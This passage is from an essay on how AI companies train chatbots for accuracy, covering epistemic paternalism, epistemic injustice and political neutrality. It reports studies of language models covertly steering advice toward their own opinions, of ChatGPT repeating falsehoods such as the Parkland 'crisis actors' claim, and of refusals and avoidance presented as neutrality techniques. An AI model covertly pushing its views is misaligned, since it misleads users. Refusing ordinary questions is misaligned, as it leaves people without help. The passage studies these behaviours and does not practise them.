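Joshi's argument is about withholding evidence, and much accuracy training withholds nothing. He doesn't count an ordinary summary of a study as interference, and he suggests that researchers avoid paternalism if they summarise the evidence representatively and keep the rest accessible. He also recommends the philosopher Endre Begby's method of mentioning the misleading fact and explaining that researchers have already taken it into account. For example, a model can tell a parent that signs of autism often appear at about the age when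 children are vaccinated, but that the large studies have already allowed for this. The parent can then use the fact when considering other questions. Joshi's objection therefore applies mainly to companies that train their models to leave such facts out.

Joshi treats courts as a special case. A juror's mistaken belief about a defendant's character matters much less than a correct verdict, and jurors can look into whatever they like after the trial. Correcting the public's view of a policy question, however, has to continue indefinitely.

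### What a listener can learn from silence

People also draw conclusions from what they don't hear. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg writes about the "no news shortcut", the assumption that if something important had happened, we would have heard about it. Goldberg considers it fairly safe when the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters would publish them, and the reports would reach us. Otherwise it can make people very confident in badly mistaken beliefs.

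An illustration with invented numbers shows how much filtering matters. Say there is a 50% chance that serious evidence against some claim exists. An open source would report it 90% of the time if it existed, and no source reports evidence that doesn't exist. If the open source is silent, the probability that the evidence exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

A filtered source would report the evidence only 10% of the time. If that source is silent, the probability is

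(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

Silence from the open source is strong evidence that there is nothing to report, but silence from the filtered source is almost no evidence. A user who mistakes the filtered source for the open one will put the chance that there is something to report at 9% when it should be 47%. If the user can't tell which source they are using and thinks each equally likely, the answer is about 33%. So filtering by some companies makes an open company's silence less reassuring to users who can't tell the two apart.

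Filtering does less damage when contrary evidence was unlikely to exist to begin with. If the chance was 2%, silence lowers it to about 0.2% when the source is unfiltered and 1.8% when it is filtered, and both are low. The question of whether vaccines cause autism is probably like this, while the minimum wage is closer to the first example. A critic could reply that people often start at 2% only because the same sources have been silent before.

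Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, describes how a group can mislead itself in this way. Three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know the same two good reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break, but keeps quiet about it because of the politicians. Each engineer therefore knows two reasons to think the dam will hold and only one to think it will break, although together they have three reasons to think it will break. Joshi concludes that an engineer who knows about the pressure should be less confident that the dam is safe.

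Raters could have a similar effect if they marked answers down for including true but awkward facts. Each omission might look trivial, and users would never see the omitted facts together.

In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) is more optimistic about experts' silence in the face of objections. He is answering Joshi and Ava Thomas Wright, who argue that the public can trust experts only if experts respond openly to objections, including bad ones, because laypeople can't tell which objections are bad. Levy points out that laypeople are no better at judging the responses. He thinks they can instead infer that if an objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This works if experts take up good objections and change their minds when they should, and if the public hears about it when they do.

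Levy limits this to the broad outlines of subjects that matter to the public, since nobody would expect the news to report that scientists had revised an estimate of future warming by a few hundredths of a degree. By his standard, a parent can dismiss a video about vaccines and autism without seeing a rebuttal. But if many people get their science news from a few chatbots, his last condition increasingly depends on how quickly their developers update them when experts change their minds.

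### Why large institutions are the wrong ones

*A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (Aird, 2022) discusses misinformation about Covid-19, such as the theory that 5G phone masts spread the virus. Aird, a philosopher, considers two remedies, removing false claims and no-platforming, which means denying someone a venue for their views. He assumes that such paternalism is sometimes justified and asks who could carry it out.

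Aird accepts that the remedy can work. After Facebook banned advertising by fake-news sites, for instance, the sharing of fake-news articles on Facebook fell by 75%. But he concludes that nobody can safely use the remedy. Whoever uses it should be in a position to serve people's epistemic interests reliably. Only governments and very large companies can use it on the necessary scale, and Aird argues that they are not in that position. Social media companies make money by holding people's attention, and one study found that false stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted. Governments have a record of misleading the public, as with the evidence used to justify the Iraq War.

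Facebook reported that it put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). That is an average of 10,000 posts per article, so one mistaken article could have led Facebook to mislabel thousands of posts.

Aird also considers the reply that a government which abuses these powers is no longer practising paternalism, because it isn't trying to improve anyone's beliefs. He imagines a government that successfully suppresses misinformation during a pandemic, then becomes corrupt and uses the same powers against journalists. Whatever we call the later censorship, it was possible only because of the earlier policy. Similarly, a company that can train a model to correct myths about vaccines can use the same methods to make it flatter the company's owner.

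The puzzle applies to AI companies, with some differences. Few organisations can afford to build a leading model, so power is at least as concentrated as in social media. But many customers pay AI companies for correct answers, which gives the companies a stronger commercial reason to be accurate than social networks have. That reason is strongest where customers can spot mistakes, as when a program fails to run, and weak on questions about the minimum wage, where no customer can show that the answer was wrong.

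Aird's conclusion that institutions cannot enact such policies is stronger than his argument supports. An institution with poor incentives may still do better than having nobody do the job, so he has shown only that giving it this power is risky. The risk is much greater if nobody outside the institution can see how it uses the power or make it stop.

### Facebook and the man-made virus

Facebook treated the origin of Covid-19 as a closed question when it was still open. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, it added the claim that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it removed from Facebook and Instagram. The additions also included the claims that vaccines don't prevent the diseases they are meant to prevent and that vaccines cause autism. Facebook warned that it might remove pages, groups and accounts that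 repeatedly shared such claims.

On 26 May, fifteen weeks later, Facebook stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made. Rosen's page attributes the change to "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) reported the change the next day.

The case shows that a company can consult respected experts and still put an unsettled claim on the same list as a refuted one. Because of this mistake, people on the largest social network could not easily see who held the view or why for fifteen weeks, and the absence of posts supporting it was no evidence against it.

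The reversal doesn't show that the virus was man-made, because the investigations Facebook cited as its reason had not reached an answer. It also doesn't discredit the whole list, since Facebook removed only this claim and kept the one about vaccines and autism. Facebook changed the rule within months, which is some evidence that a company can correct itself.

Facebook's critics could see what they were objecting to more easily than a chatbot's critics usually can, because the company had published the rule and people whose posts disappeared knew what they had written. If an AI company had labeled the same claim "false" in February 2021, its model would have denied or omitted the claim, and nobody would have had a deleted post to complain about. Changing the label in May would not have changed the model until the company retrained it. On the other hand, Facebook removed other people's speech,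 which is what Mill objected to, whereas a model's answer leaves everyone else free to publish.

### One answer in place of many sources

Someone who looks up the minimum wage with a traditional search engine gets a list that may include a university study, a trade union's website and a restaurant owners' association. A chatbot typically gives one answer. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) worry in *AI as Part of Self* that AI may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. People then get less practice at source monitoring, psychologists' term for keeping track of where a claim came from and whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone.

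Source monitoring, or keeping track of where a claim came from, lets people discount the claim if they distrust its source. A reader who sees that a restaurant owners' association paid for a study can treat its findings with caution. Once a model has blended that study with five others, the reader can't easily do this, and can't tell whether the six were independent or all used the same data. Readers may also miss disagreements between studies. Two contradictory studies are easy to notice in a list, but a model may summarize them as finding "generally modest" effects.

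Search engines are gatekeepers as well, since a company ranks the results and many people look only at the first few. Chatbots can also provide links, which restore some of the access to sources that a single answer removes, but people may not follow them. Rosen reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a Facebook warning label on a post did not go on to view the post. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people open posts that have no label, but it suggests that many people read no further than a verdict even when the source is one click away.

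A single answer can also hide that it takes a side. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models steer advice towards their own opinions without saying so. The researchers used a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model disagreed with the user's view. When they cancelled the disagreement signal, replies that had pushed towards the model's side followed the user instead. Cancelling it made no difference when they had asked the model to argue for an assigned side. They tested only three open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial systems. They want models to disclose when their own position is shaping the advice, much as newspapers print "Opinion" above a column.

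*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues more broadly for keeping many voices. It warns that treating AI as a superior intermediary could harm the people who pass scientific findings on to the public, such as journalists, and prefers a decentralised system in which they continue to challenge each other's accounts.

### Settings that users cannot see

A company can also influence a model's answers after training, by adding standing instructions or safety filters, or by sending some questions to a different version of the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tests whether such settings change what models say about disputed science.

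They asked models to rate the scientific reliability of three statements from 0 to 100. One was accepted evolutionary theory. Another was a strong form of Lamarckism, the rejected idea that children inherit traits their parents acquired, such as muscles built by exercise. The third imitated the work of Frank Salter, a writer popular on the far right. It began with the accepted idea that animals favour close relatives, then claimed that migration and mixing damage a people's shared genetic heritage, which mainstream evolutionary biology rejects.

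The researchers tested over 25 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok between October 2025 and February 2026. Every model gave the accepted theory a mean score of 95 or more and Lamarckism 5 or less. Scores for the third statement differed between models. In November, the default "Fast" versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, rated it 70 to 75, while other companies' models averaged between 15 and 45.

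Grok's score also depended on when the researchers asked and whether they used the public website or the API, which programmers use to send questions to a model.

| Date | Version of Grok | Mean score by API | Mean score on website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October – 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
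| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first round, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later, they had settled between 70 and 75, although no version change had been announced. In the meantime, Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's standing instructions, which Scarso and colleagues treat as a likely sign of an unannounced change. The February mean of 5.5 averages 13 scores of zero and two of about 40, and they interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a real rating.

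Other companies' models varied too. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 attempts, explaining that a number would lend the statement scientific credibility. Through the API, it gave a score of 25 every time. Later versions of Claude gave a score of 15 without refusing. Scarso and colleagues regret this and consider refusal the most defensible response. That is debatable, since a user who sees a score of 15 at least learns that the evidence is poor.

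The test was artificial because the researchers told each model to ignore moral and political considerations and reply with a single number, which few people would do when asking about migration. They studied only one disputed theory, and because they couldn't see the companies' settings, they can't say what caused any particular change. But they showed that a user who asked Grok the same question on the same website in different months could get opposite verdicts without any explanation. Critics of gatekeeping care more about this than about which verdict was right, because users can't challenge a decision if they don't know it was made.

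It also complicates the case against accuracy training in particular. A company could train a model carefully, with labels that outsiders had checked, and then change its answers with a line of instructions. Critics who looked only at the training would miss the change.

### Declining to train is also a choice

Defenders of accuracy training reply that a company can't avoid selecting what people hear. If it doesn't reward accurate answers, its model will still answer a parent's question about vaccines, based on its training text, the wording of the question and its raters' tastes. People who publish a lot, some of them for money or a cause, would then have more influence than people who have studied the subject. A company that knows its model repeats a myth and doesn't correct it has also chosen what its users will hear.

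This reply shows that a company cannot stay neutral by choosing not to train for accuracy. It fits Joshi's view that selecting and summarising are not interference in themselves. It also makes Aird's puzzle harder to apply, because the institutions he discusses could leave posts up, whereas a company that offers a chatbot has to give people some answer.

But having to select doesn't justify every selection a company makes. A newspaper can't print every letter it receives, but readers would still have good reason to object if it secretly threw away all the letters from one side. Critics can accept that a model should say vaccines don't cause autism, and explain why, while objecting to a training label that treats one view of the minimum wage's effect on jobs as correct. The company can't avoid influencing what users believe about the minimum wage, but it doesn't have to tell its raters to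 mark an answer down for mentioning the studies that found job losses.

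## The case from epistemic injustice: whose word and whose concepts count

Mill worried mainly about listeners, who lose something when they never hear the other side. Accuracy training may also wrong speakers. A company that decides which statements count as true has to decide whose word to accept as evidence, and it may unfairly discount some people's word. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

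### Disbelief and missing words

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, discusses a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. She has a good reason, because Ripley has the rings that Dickie told her he would never remove (*Epistemic Injustice*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He thinks he is helping a distressed young woman to be objective, but he believes her less than he should because she is a woman, and so he fails to learn who killed his son. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are.

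Another of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in Alabama in 1935 convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of raping a young white woman. His lawyer has shown that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. But when Robinson explains that he helped the woman with her chores because he felt sorry for her, he loses whatever trust the jurors had in him, since they can't accept that a Black man might pity a white woman. In Fricker's reading, they sincerely conclude that he is guilty. Like Greenleaf, they believe they are judging the facts, so a company that sincerely cares about accuracy can make the same mistake.

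*Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (Fricker, 2006) describes a different injustice, which affects people who lack the words for what has happened to them. Its central example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor's repeated unwanted advances. Wood struggled to explain to an official why she had left, because the behaviour had no common name. Women organising a public meeting about the behaviour needed a name for it to use in their publicity, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

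Fricker uses the term hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice for cases where people can't make their experience understood because others formed the shared concepts without them. It doesn't require a prejudiced individual. Before medicine recognised postnatal depression, a doctor could miss it without any ill will, though only the patient suffered from the gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that prejudice could make things worse if a woman already struggling to describe her condition met a doctor who tended not to believe women.

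### People who stop talking

In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, the American philosopher Kristie Dotson (2011) starts from the fact that speakers depend on their listeners. Listeners silence speakers when, through a harmful kind of ignorance, they fail to give speakers what they need to communicate.

An interview with Dotson, The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love*, quotes her definitions of testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering. Quieting happens when an audience "fails to identify a speaker as a knower", as Greenleaf does with Marge. Smothering happens when speakers cut their testimony down to what the audience has shown it can understand. Dotson traces her interest in the subject to the age of 15, when her family became homeless and had to separate. Even people who wanted to help didn't understand what help she needed, and she eventually stopped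 telling them.

A chatbot could have either effect. Suppose someone describes an unusual illness, and the chatbot twice replies that the cause is probably anxiety. It has treated the account as a symptom instead of as information, and the person may leave the illness out next time. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) cites a study that found a similar problem with an older technology: African American users had trouble controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke.

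Smothering is hard to study because it leaves no record of what people would have said. Chatbots could also reduce smothering. A chatbot doesn't get impatient, and some people may tell it things they would hide from a doctor.

### When the official source is behind

A company's list of acceptable sources will probably include health agencies, government statistics and established newspapers. These institutions usually check their claims more carefully than anonymous posters do. But if raters accept nothing else, they will disregard an eyewitness's account until an institution repeats it.

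Kay and colleagues describe how residents of Flint, Michigan, reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage after the city council decided in 2013 to take its water from the polluted Flint River. The authorities repeatedly dismissed their complaints, but academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead. A rater who checked the sentence "Flint's tap water is unsafe" against the authorities' statements at the time would have labelled it false, even though the people drinking the water were a better source.

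Long Covid is a similar case. In early 2020, health bodies expected people with mild Covid-19 to recover in about two weeks. Some people stayed ill for months, found each other online, and compared symptoms. In May 2020 one of them, Elisa Perego, used the hashtag #LongCovid, and the name spread. The World Health Organization published a clinical definition in October 2021.

Suppose a company had trained a chatbot in the summer of 2020, using only official documents to label claims about Covid-19. The chatbot might have told a patient with three months of exhaustion that mild cases last two weeks and that something else was probably wrong, which would have discounted the patient's testimony. It might also have lacked a concept for the illness, although patients had already supplied one. Wood's main obstacle was the lack of a word, but these patients already had one and needed institutions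 to accept it.

Better labelling would have avoided much of this. The evidence supported the claim that most people with mild Covid-19 recover within weeks, but not the claim that none of them stay ill for months. A rater who marks a claim false because no official source confirms it mistakes missing evidence for contrary evidence. A defender of accuracy training can therefore agree with the critic here, since the treatment that was unfair to patients would also have made the model less accurate.

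It doesn't follow that a company should believe whatever patients report. Some people blame headaches and other symptoms on mobile phone signals. In blind tests, such people generally couldn't tell whether a transmitter was on. They had real symptoms but were wrong about the cause. Long Covid is a well-known case partly because the patients were right, and a fair test of lay testimony would have to include cases where patients were wrong.

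People are usually good witnesses to what happened to them but worse at identifying its causes. A mother who blames a vaccine for her son's autism may be the best source on when his speech changed, but she can't tell from one child whether the vaccine was responsible. A model can accept her account of what she saw and still reject her explanation. That isn't testimonial injustice, because the model rejects the explanation based on the evidence, not because of who she is.

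### Four forms of injustice in generative AI

Kay and colleagues, who work at Google, extend Fricker's ideas to programs that generate text and images. They distinguish four forms.

In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudice or slander absorbed from its training data. In January 2023, the company NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 prompts based on known falsehoods, and ChatGPT complied with 80 of them. Two months later, a version running on GPT-4 complied with all 100. In one answer, ChatGPT repeated the claim that victims of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and their families were "crisis actors" hired to promote gun control. The test shows what the model would write on request, not what it told ordinary users. Accuracy training should make such answers rarer, so this form of injustice is partly an argument for that training.

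In manipulative testimonial injustice, people deliberately use AI to discredit others. Kay and colleagues include false accusations of fakery, such as a Missouri congressional candidate's claim that the video of police killing George Floyd was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). The candidate didn't need to use a model, because people knew such fakes were possible.

Generative hermeneutical ignorance occurs when an AI system misrepresents a group because it lacks cultural understanding. For example, the image generator Midjourney produced pictures of a time traveller taking selfies with Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors, all grinning like modern Americans. This example comes from a blogger's comments on one set of images, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

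In generative hermeneutical access injustice, people get worse information because of who they are or which language they speak. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew. This stretches Fricker's term, since the users had the concepts they needed and lacked only a reliable number. But it is clearly a failure of accuracy, because two different death tolls for one strike can't both be right. A company that buys most of its truth labels in English may miss such differences between languages.

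### Concepts that a model never uses

A model can answer accurately and still leave out a way of understanding the question. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) adds another form of epistemic injustice, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which a culture gradually loses its concepts because people rely on models that answer using another culture's concepts.

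Mollema's example is the Akan people, many of whom live in Ghana. They use the concept *okra* for what gives life to the body, and *ntoro* for a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, among other questions, and he reports that the answers used neither concept. A model can define *okra* if someone asks about the word, but Mollema objects that it doesn't use the concept to explain anything. He doesn't want Akan ideas to be the default answer, but he thinks leaving them out makes it impossible for cultures to learn from each other through these systems.

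Mollema considers the objection that cultures share most of their everyday knowledge, such as knowing to take an umbrella when it looks like rain. He replies that models preserve this shared knowledge because it is common in the training data. The ideas at risk are the rare ones that belong to a single culture.

Accuracy training could add to the problem. A rater who followed TruthfulQA's strict standard would mark down the answer that *okra* gives life to the body, because it is true only within a tradition. The rater could accept "Many Akan people believe that *okra* gives life to the body", which is true on any view. But that answer presents the concept as a fact about the Akan rather than as an idea the reader might use in their own thinking. Most people would probably consider this a fair compromise in a biology lesson, but it is less satisfying for a question that biology doesn't settle,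 such as what makes a good father.

Mollema's questions show that one chatbot omitted some concepts, but the claim that people will lose those concepts is still a prediction. To test it, researchers could follow young people in Ghana for several years and see whether heavy chatbot users came to use Akan concepts less than similar people who didn't use chatbots heavily. They would also have to account for English-language schooling and television, which push people in the same direction.

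### Testing whether a poster's job matters

Testimonial injustice is easier to test, because researchers can change the speaker while keeping the claim the same. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, did this with claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. They attached each claim to invented social media profiles and varied details such as the poster's job. One false claim, about Connecticut's income from slot machines, came from a line cook in one version and an accountant in another. They then measured the model's probability for the answer "False". Because they assigned the jobs at random, a poster's job carried no information about whether the claim was true.

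The researchers compared models from several laboratories before and after post-training. Training slightly changes how a model responds to irrelevant details, such as a poster's star sign or favourite colour, so they counted an effect only if it was larger than that background change. Two models met this standard, and both were trained with Tülu-3, a post-training recipe that anyone can download and reuse. After training, their responses expressed more doubt about service and manual workers, relative to professionals, than before. The increase was less than one percentage point.

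Meta's own post-training had no such effect, although it started from the same base model as one of the two. Post-training by Alibaba and the French company Mistral didn't have a reliable effect either. All the models, including the two that became more suspicious, got better at telling true claims from false ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy scores would have missed the bias.

AlDahoul and Zaki then examined the internal activity of one of the two models, OLMo-2 32B, to find out whether post-training had made it better at detecting the poster's job. It hadn't, since a probe could identify the job almost perfectly both before and after. To see how the model used this information, they measured the typical difference in its internal activity between lower- and higher-status posters, then added that difference artificially. A shift in the lower-status direction made the model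 more likely to answer "true" before post-training, but more likely to answer "false" afterwards.

The model had always encoded the job, but training reversed what the model associated with it. The reversal appeared while the model was learning to imitate example conversations, before the training that rewards preferred answers. The researchers searched all 866,138 of those conversations but couldn't find the cause. A company could therefore introduce this kind of bias without anyone intending it or writing a single slanted truth label.

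The practical effect was very small. Only about 2% of matched pairs got different verdicts on which answer the model favoured. Before training, those differences slightly favoured the lower-status posters, and afterwards they roughly balanced out. In its verdicts, the model mainly lost a small leniency towards lower-status posters and did not begin to treat workers worse than professionals.

In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran a similar test on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None showed more doubt towards lower-status posters than higher-status ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards lower-status posters. All seven showed more doubt when a poster had two earlier posts rated false, which is reasonable because past false posts are evidence about reliability. The test used invented profiles, English-language claims about American politics and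 a few jobs, so it can't rule out bias against other groups.

### Nationality and party

There is some evidence of such bias. AlDahoul and Zaki cite Germani and Spitale (2025), who found that how much models agreed with the same statement depended on the nationality they were told its author had. They also cite Renault and co-authors (2025), who found that the chatbots people use to check social media posts rated posts by Republicans as less accurate.

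The finding about Republicans is harder to interpret because the researchers observed real posts and didn't assign authors to them, and Republicans and Democrats post different things. Suppose 30% of the Republican posts in a sample were false and 20% of the Democratic ones. A chatbot that ignored the author and judged every claim correctly would still rate the Republican posts as less accurate on average. If the percentages were reversed, a chatbot biased against Republicans might show no gap.

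Users also choose which posts to ask about and may pick the most outrageous ones from the side they dislike. Researchers can compare the chatbot's ratings with those of human fact-checkers, but the result then depends on whether the fact-checkers are fair. The political lean of the training data could also produce a gap by affecting how a model judges certain claims, whoever posts them.

It is cleaner to keep the post the same and change only the poster's label. AlDahoul and Zaki did this in a secondary test, labeling the posters of 552 politically neutral claims "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Post-training made two models more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats, and a third less so. AlDahoul and Zaki treat these results cautiously, partly because a model may react to anyone who announces their politics in a profile.

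### When discounting someone's word is unjust

On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so a critic has to show more than that a model gave someone too little credibility. Fricker holds that listeners should match their trust to the evidence that a speaker is telling the truth, so doubting an unreliable source is not unjust. She adds that even an undeserved doubt can be innocent. In her example, a philosopher looks up an academic, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on ethics, although he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker thinks the philosopher has made a mistake but done him no injustice, and would have done him none even if her search had been careless.

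According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker defines a prejudicial stereotype partly by its resistance to counter-evidence, which comes from ethically bad feelings about a group. A model that links line cooks with falsehood presumably has no such feelings, so it is hard to accuse it of prejudice in this sense. It may make more sense to ask whether the company behind the model is prejudiced.

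The encyclopedia gives the example of Solomon, a boy from an isolated village who believes that women are bad at abstract thinking, because everyone around him says so and he has seen no evidence against it. He isn't to blame until he goes to university, studies beside very capable women, and still doesn't change his mind. Similarly, a company that unknowingly uses a biased training recipe has made an innocent mistake. If it reads an audit that found the bias and doesn't check its own models, it is more to blame, like Solomon at university.

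A company that prefers official sources because they are usually right isn't prejudiced either. But the effect can still be unfair when people are missing from the official record for reasons unrelated to their reliability. In early 2020, many people who were ill at home couldn't get a Covid-19 test because hospitals and health services were rationing tests, so they later had no positive result to show a doctor. Hermeneutical injustice seems the better charge here, because it concerns unfair exclusion and doesn't require prejudice.

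In such cases, Fricker suggests that listeners should allow for the difficulty a speaker faces, look for other evidence, and reserve judgement if they can't find enough. That is different from labelling the excluded group's claims "true". In training, reserving judgement could mean giving raters a third option, "not yet established", and telling them to use it when nobody has studied the only people in a position to know.

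### Whether dissenters can complain

Political and religious dissenters also object that AI companies don't take their word seriously, and some of them could have a good case. If a model rated a claim about slot machines as less credible because the poster was a Republican or a Muslim, it would be discounting the person's word for a reason irrelevant to the claim. This could be unjust even if the group had power elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can be marginalised in one setting and not in another. Conservative Christians, for example, might be influential in a state legislature but rare among a company's raters, which is one argument for representative panels.

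Most disputes with dissenters, though, are about what they say rather than who they are. If a creationist gets the answer from a model that the Earth is billions of years old, a geologist would get the same answer. On Fricker's account, that isn't testimonial injustice. Religious believers in large traditions would also struggle to show hermeneutical injustice, since the written record is full of their concepts. Believers in a small oral tradition could make that argument more easily.

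Some philosophers would count more dismissals of dissenters as unjust. Lowe (*Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, 2024) argues that people can be prejudiced against the content of a claim as well as the person making it, and that this is common enough to require a new approach to reducing testimonial injustice. On this view, a rater who marks a claim false because it sounds like something a crank would say could wrong the person who made it.

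But content prejudice has to mean rejecting a claim without regard to the evidence. If it meant rejecting any unpopular claim, telling a flat-Earther that the Earth is round would count as prejudice. A scientist who thought in February 2021 that Covid-19 might be man-made could fairly have complained that Facebook was removing the claim before anyone had settled the question. Someone who says that vaccines cause autism can't make the same complaint, because researchers took that claim seriously enough to test it thoroughly.

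## The case for presenting a dispute instead of ruling on it

A model could avoid many of these complaints by describing the disagreement and letting the user decide. Critics of gatekeeping couldn't say the company had settled the minimum wage debate for everyone, and dissenters would find their own view in the answer. But supporters of this approach have to explain what makes a description fair and which questions should get one.

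### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, first rejects some simpler rules. A model trained never to change anyone's mind would hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever a user was about to change their mind. Requiring the model to say only true things isn't enough either, because carefully chosen facts can mislead. Stray also finds "objectivity" too vague to apply.

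Stray's own rule for controversial topics is that the model should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

Say a company surveys supporters and opponents of the death penalty about three possible answers, with these invented results:

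| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| B | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| C | 20% | 20% | none |

A company that simply looked for the smallest gap would choose C, which most people on both sides dislike. The formal version by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoids this. It first discards any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. A does better than C with both sides, so C drops out. A and B both stay, because B does better with supporters and A with opponents. Economists call the remaining set the Pareto frontier. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer, the rule then picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest

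|*s*₁ − *s*₂|,

which is A. Total approval doesn't matter at this stage, so B would still lose to A if 90% of supporters approved of it.

The rule can make odd choices when there are few answers to pick from. Suppose one answer has 75% and 44% approval from the two sides, and the only alternative has 45% from each. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the alternative, even though it raises one side's approval by only one point and lowers the other's by 30. Stray and colleagues show that if answers varied continuously, the frontier would normally cross the line of equal approval at exactly one point, so a company could look for a better compromise, though in practice it can test only a limited number of answers.

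Stray and colleagues defend the rule as a way to keep the trust of people on both sides, as a mediator does by staying neutral. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than rival sources for hostile groups. They think some widely used AI systems should be neutral, but not that every system must be.

### What both sides approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 7,434 Americans and 20 policy disputes, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected five models' normal answers to them. They also had GPT-5.4 write three answers to each question, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Participants stated their position on an issue and rated an answer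 without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
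| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. Grok's normal answers are a mild real-life version of answer C, because the two sides liked them almost equally but both preferred the balanced answer.

Participants approved of the balanced answer almost as much as one that argued their own side, with average approval only about 0.06 lower. Their ratings of whether the answer was fair were lower by 0.02 or less. Approval fell more on some issues, by 26 points among conservatives on abortion and by 14 points among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all.

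These results are encouraging for disputes about values, but the researchers measured approval and didn't test what anyone learned. The study also covered only the United States. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so other models might do better or worse.

### Eight ways to get closer to neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no answer can be completely neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with their own opinions write the training text and rate the answers, and even a model that is balanced on average can give a slanted answer.

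Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it in a single answer, a whole system or all the systems people use.

| Applies to | Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly | The reply may confuse or frustrate the user |
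| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Answers get long, and weak views may look strong |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The slant can still do harm |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer, whoever they are | Users have less control |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | Other views get less of a hearing |
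| One system | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall leaning | The leaning remains |
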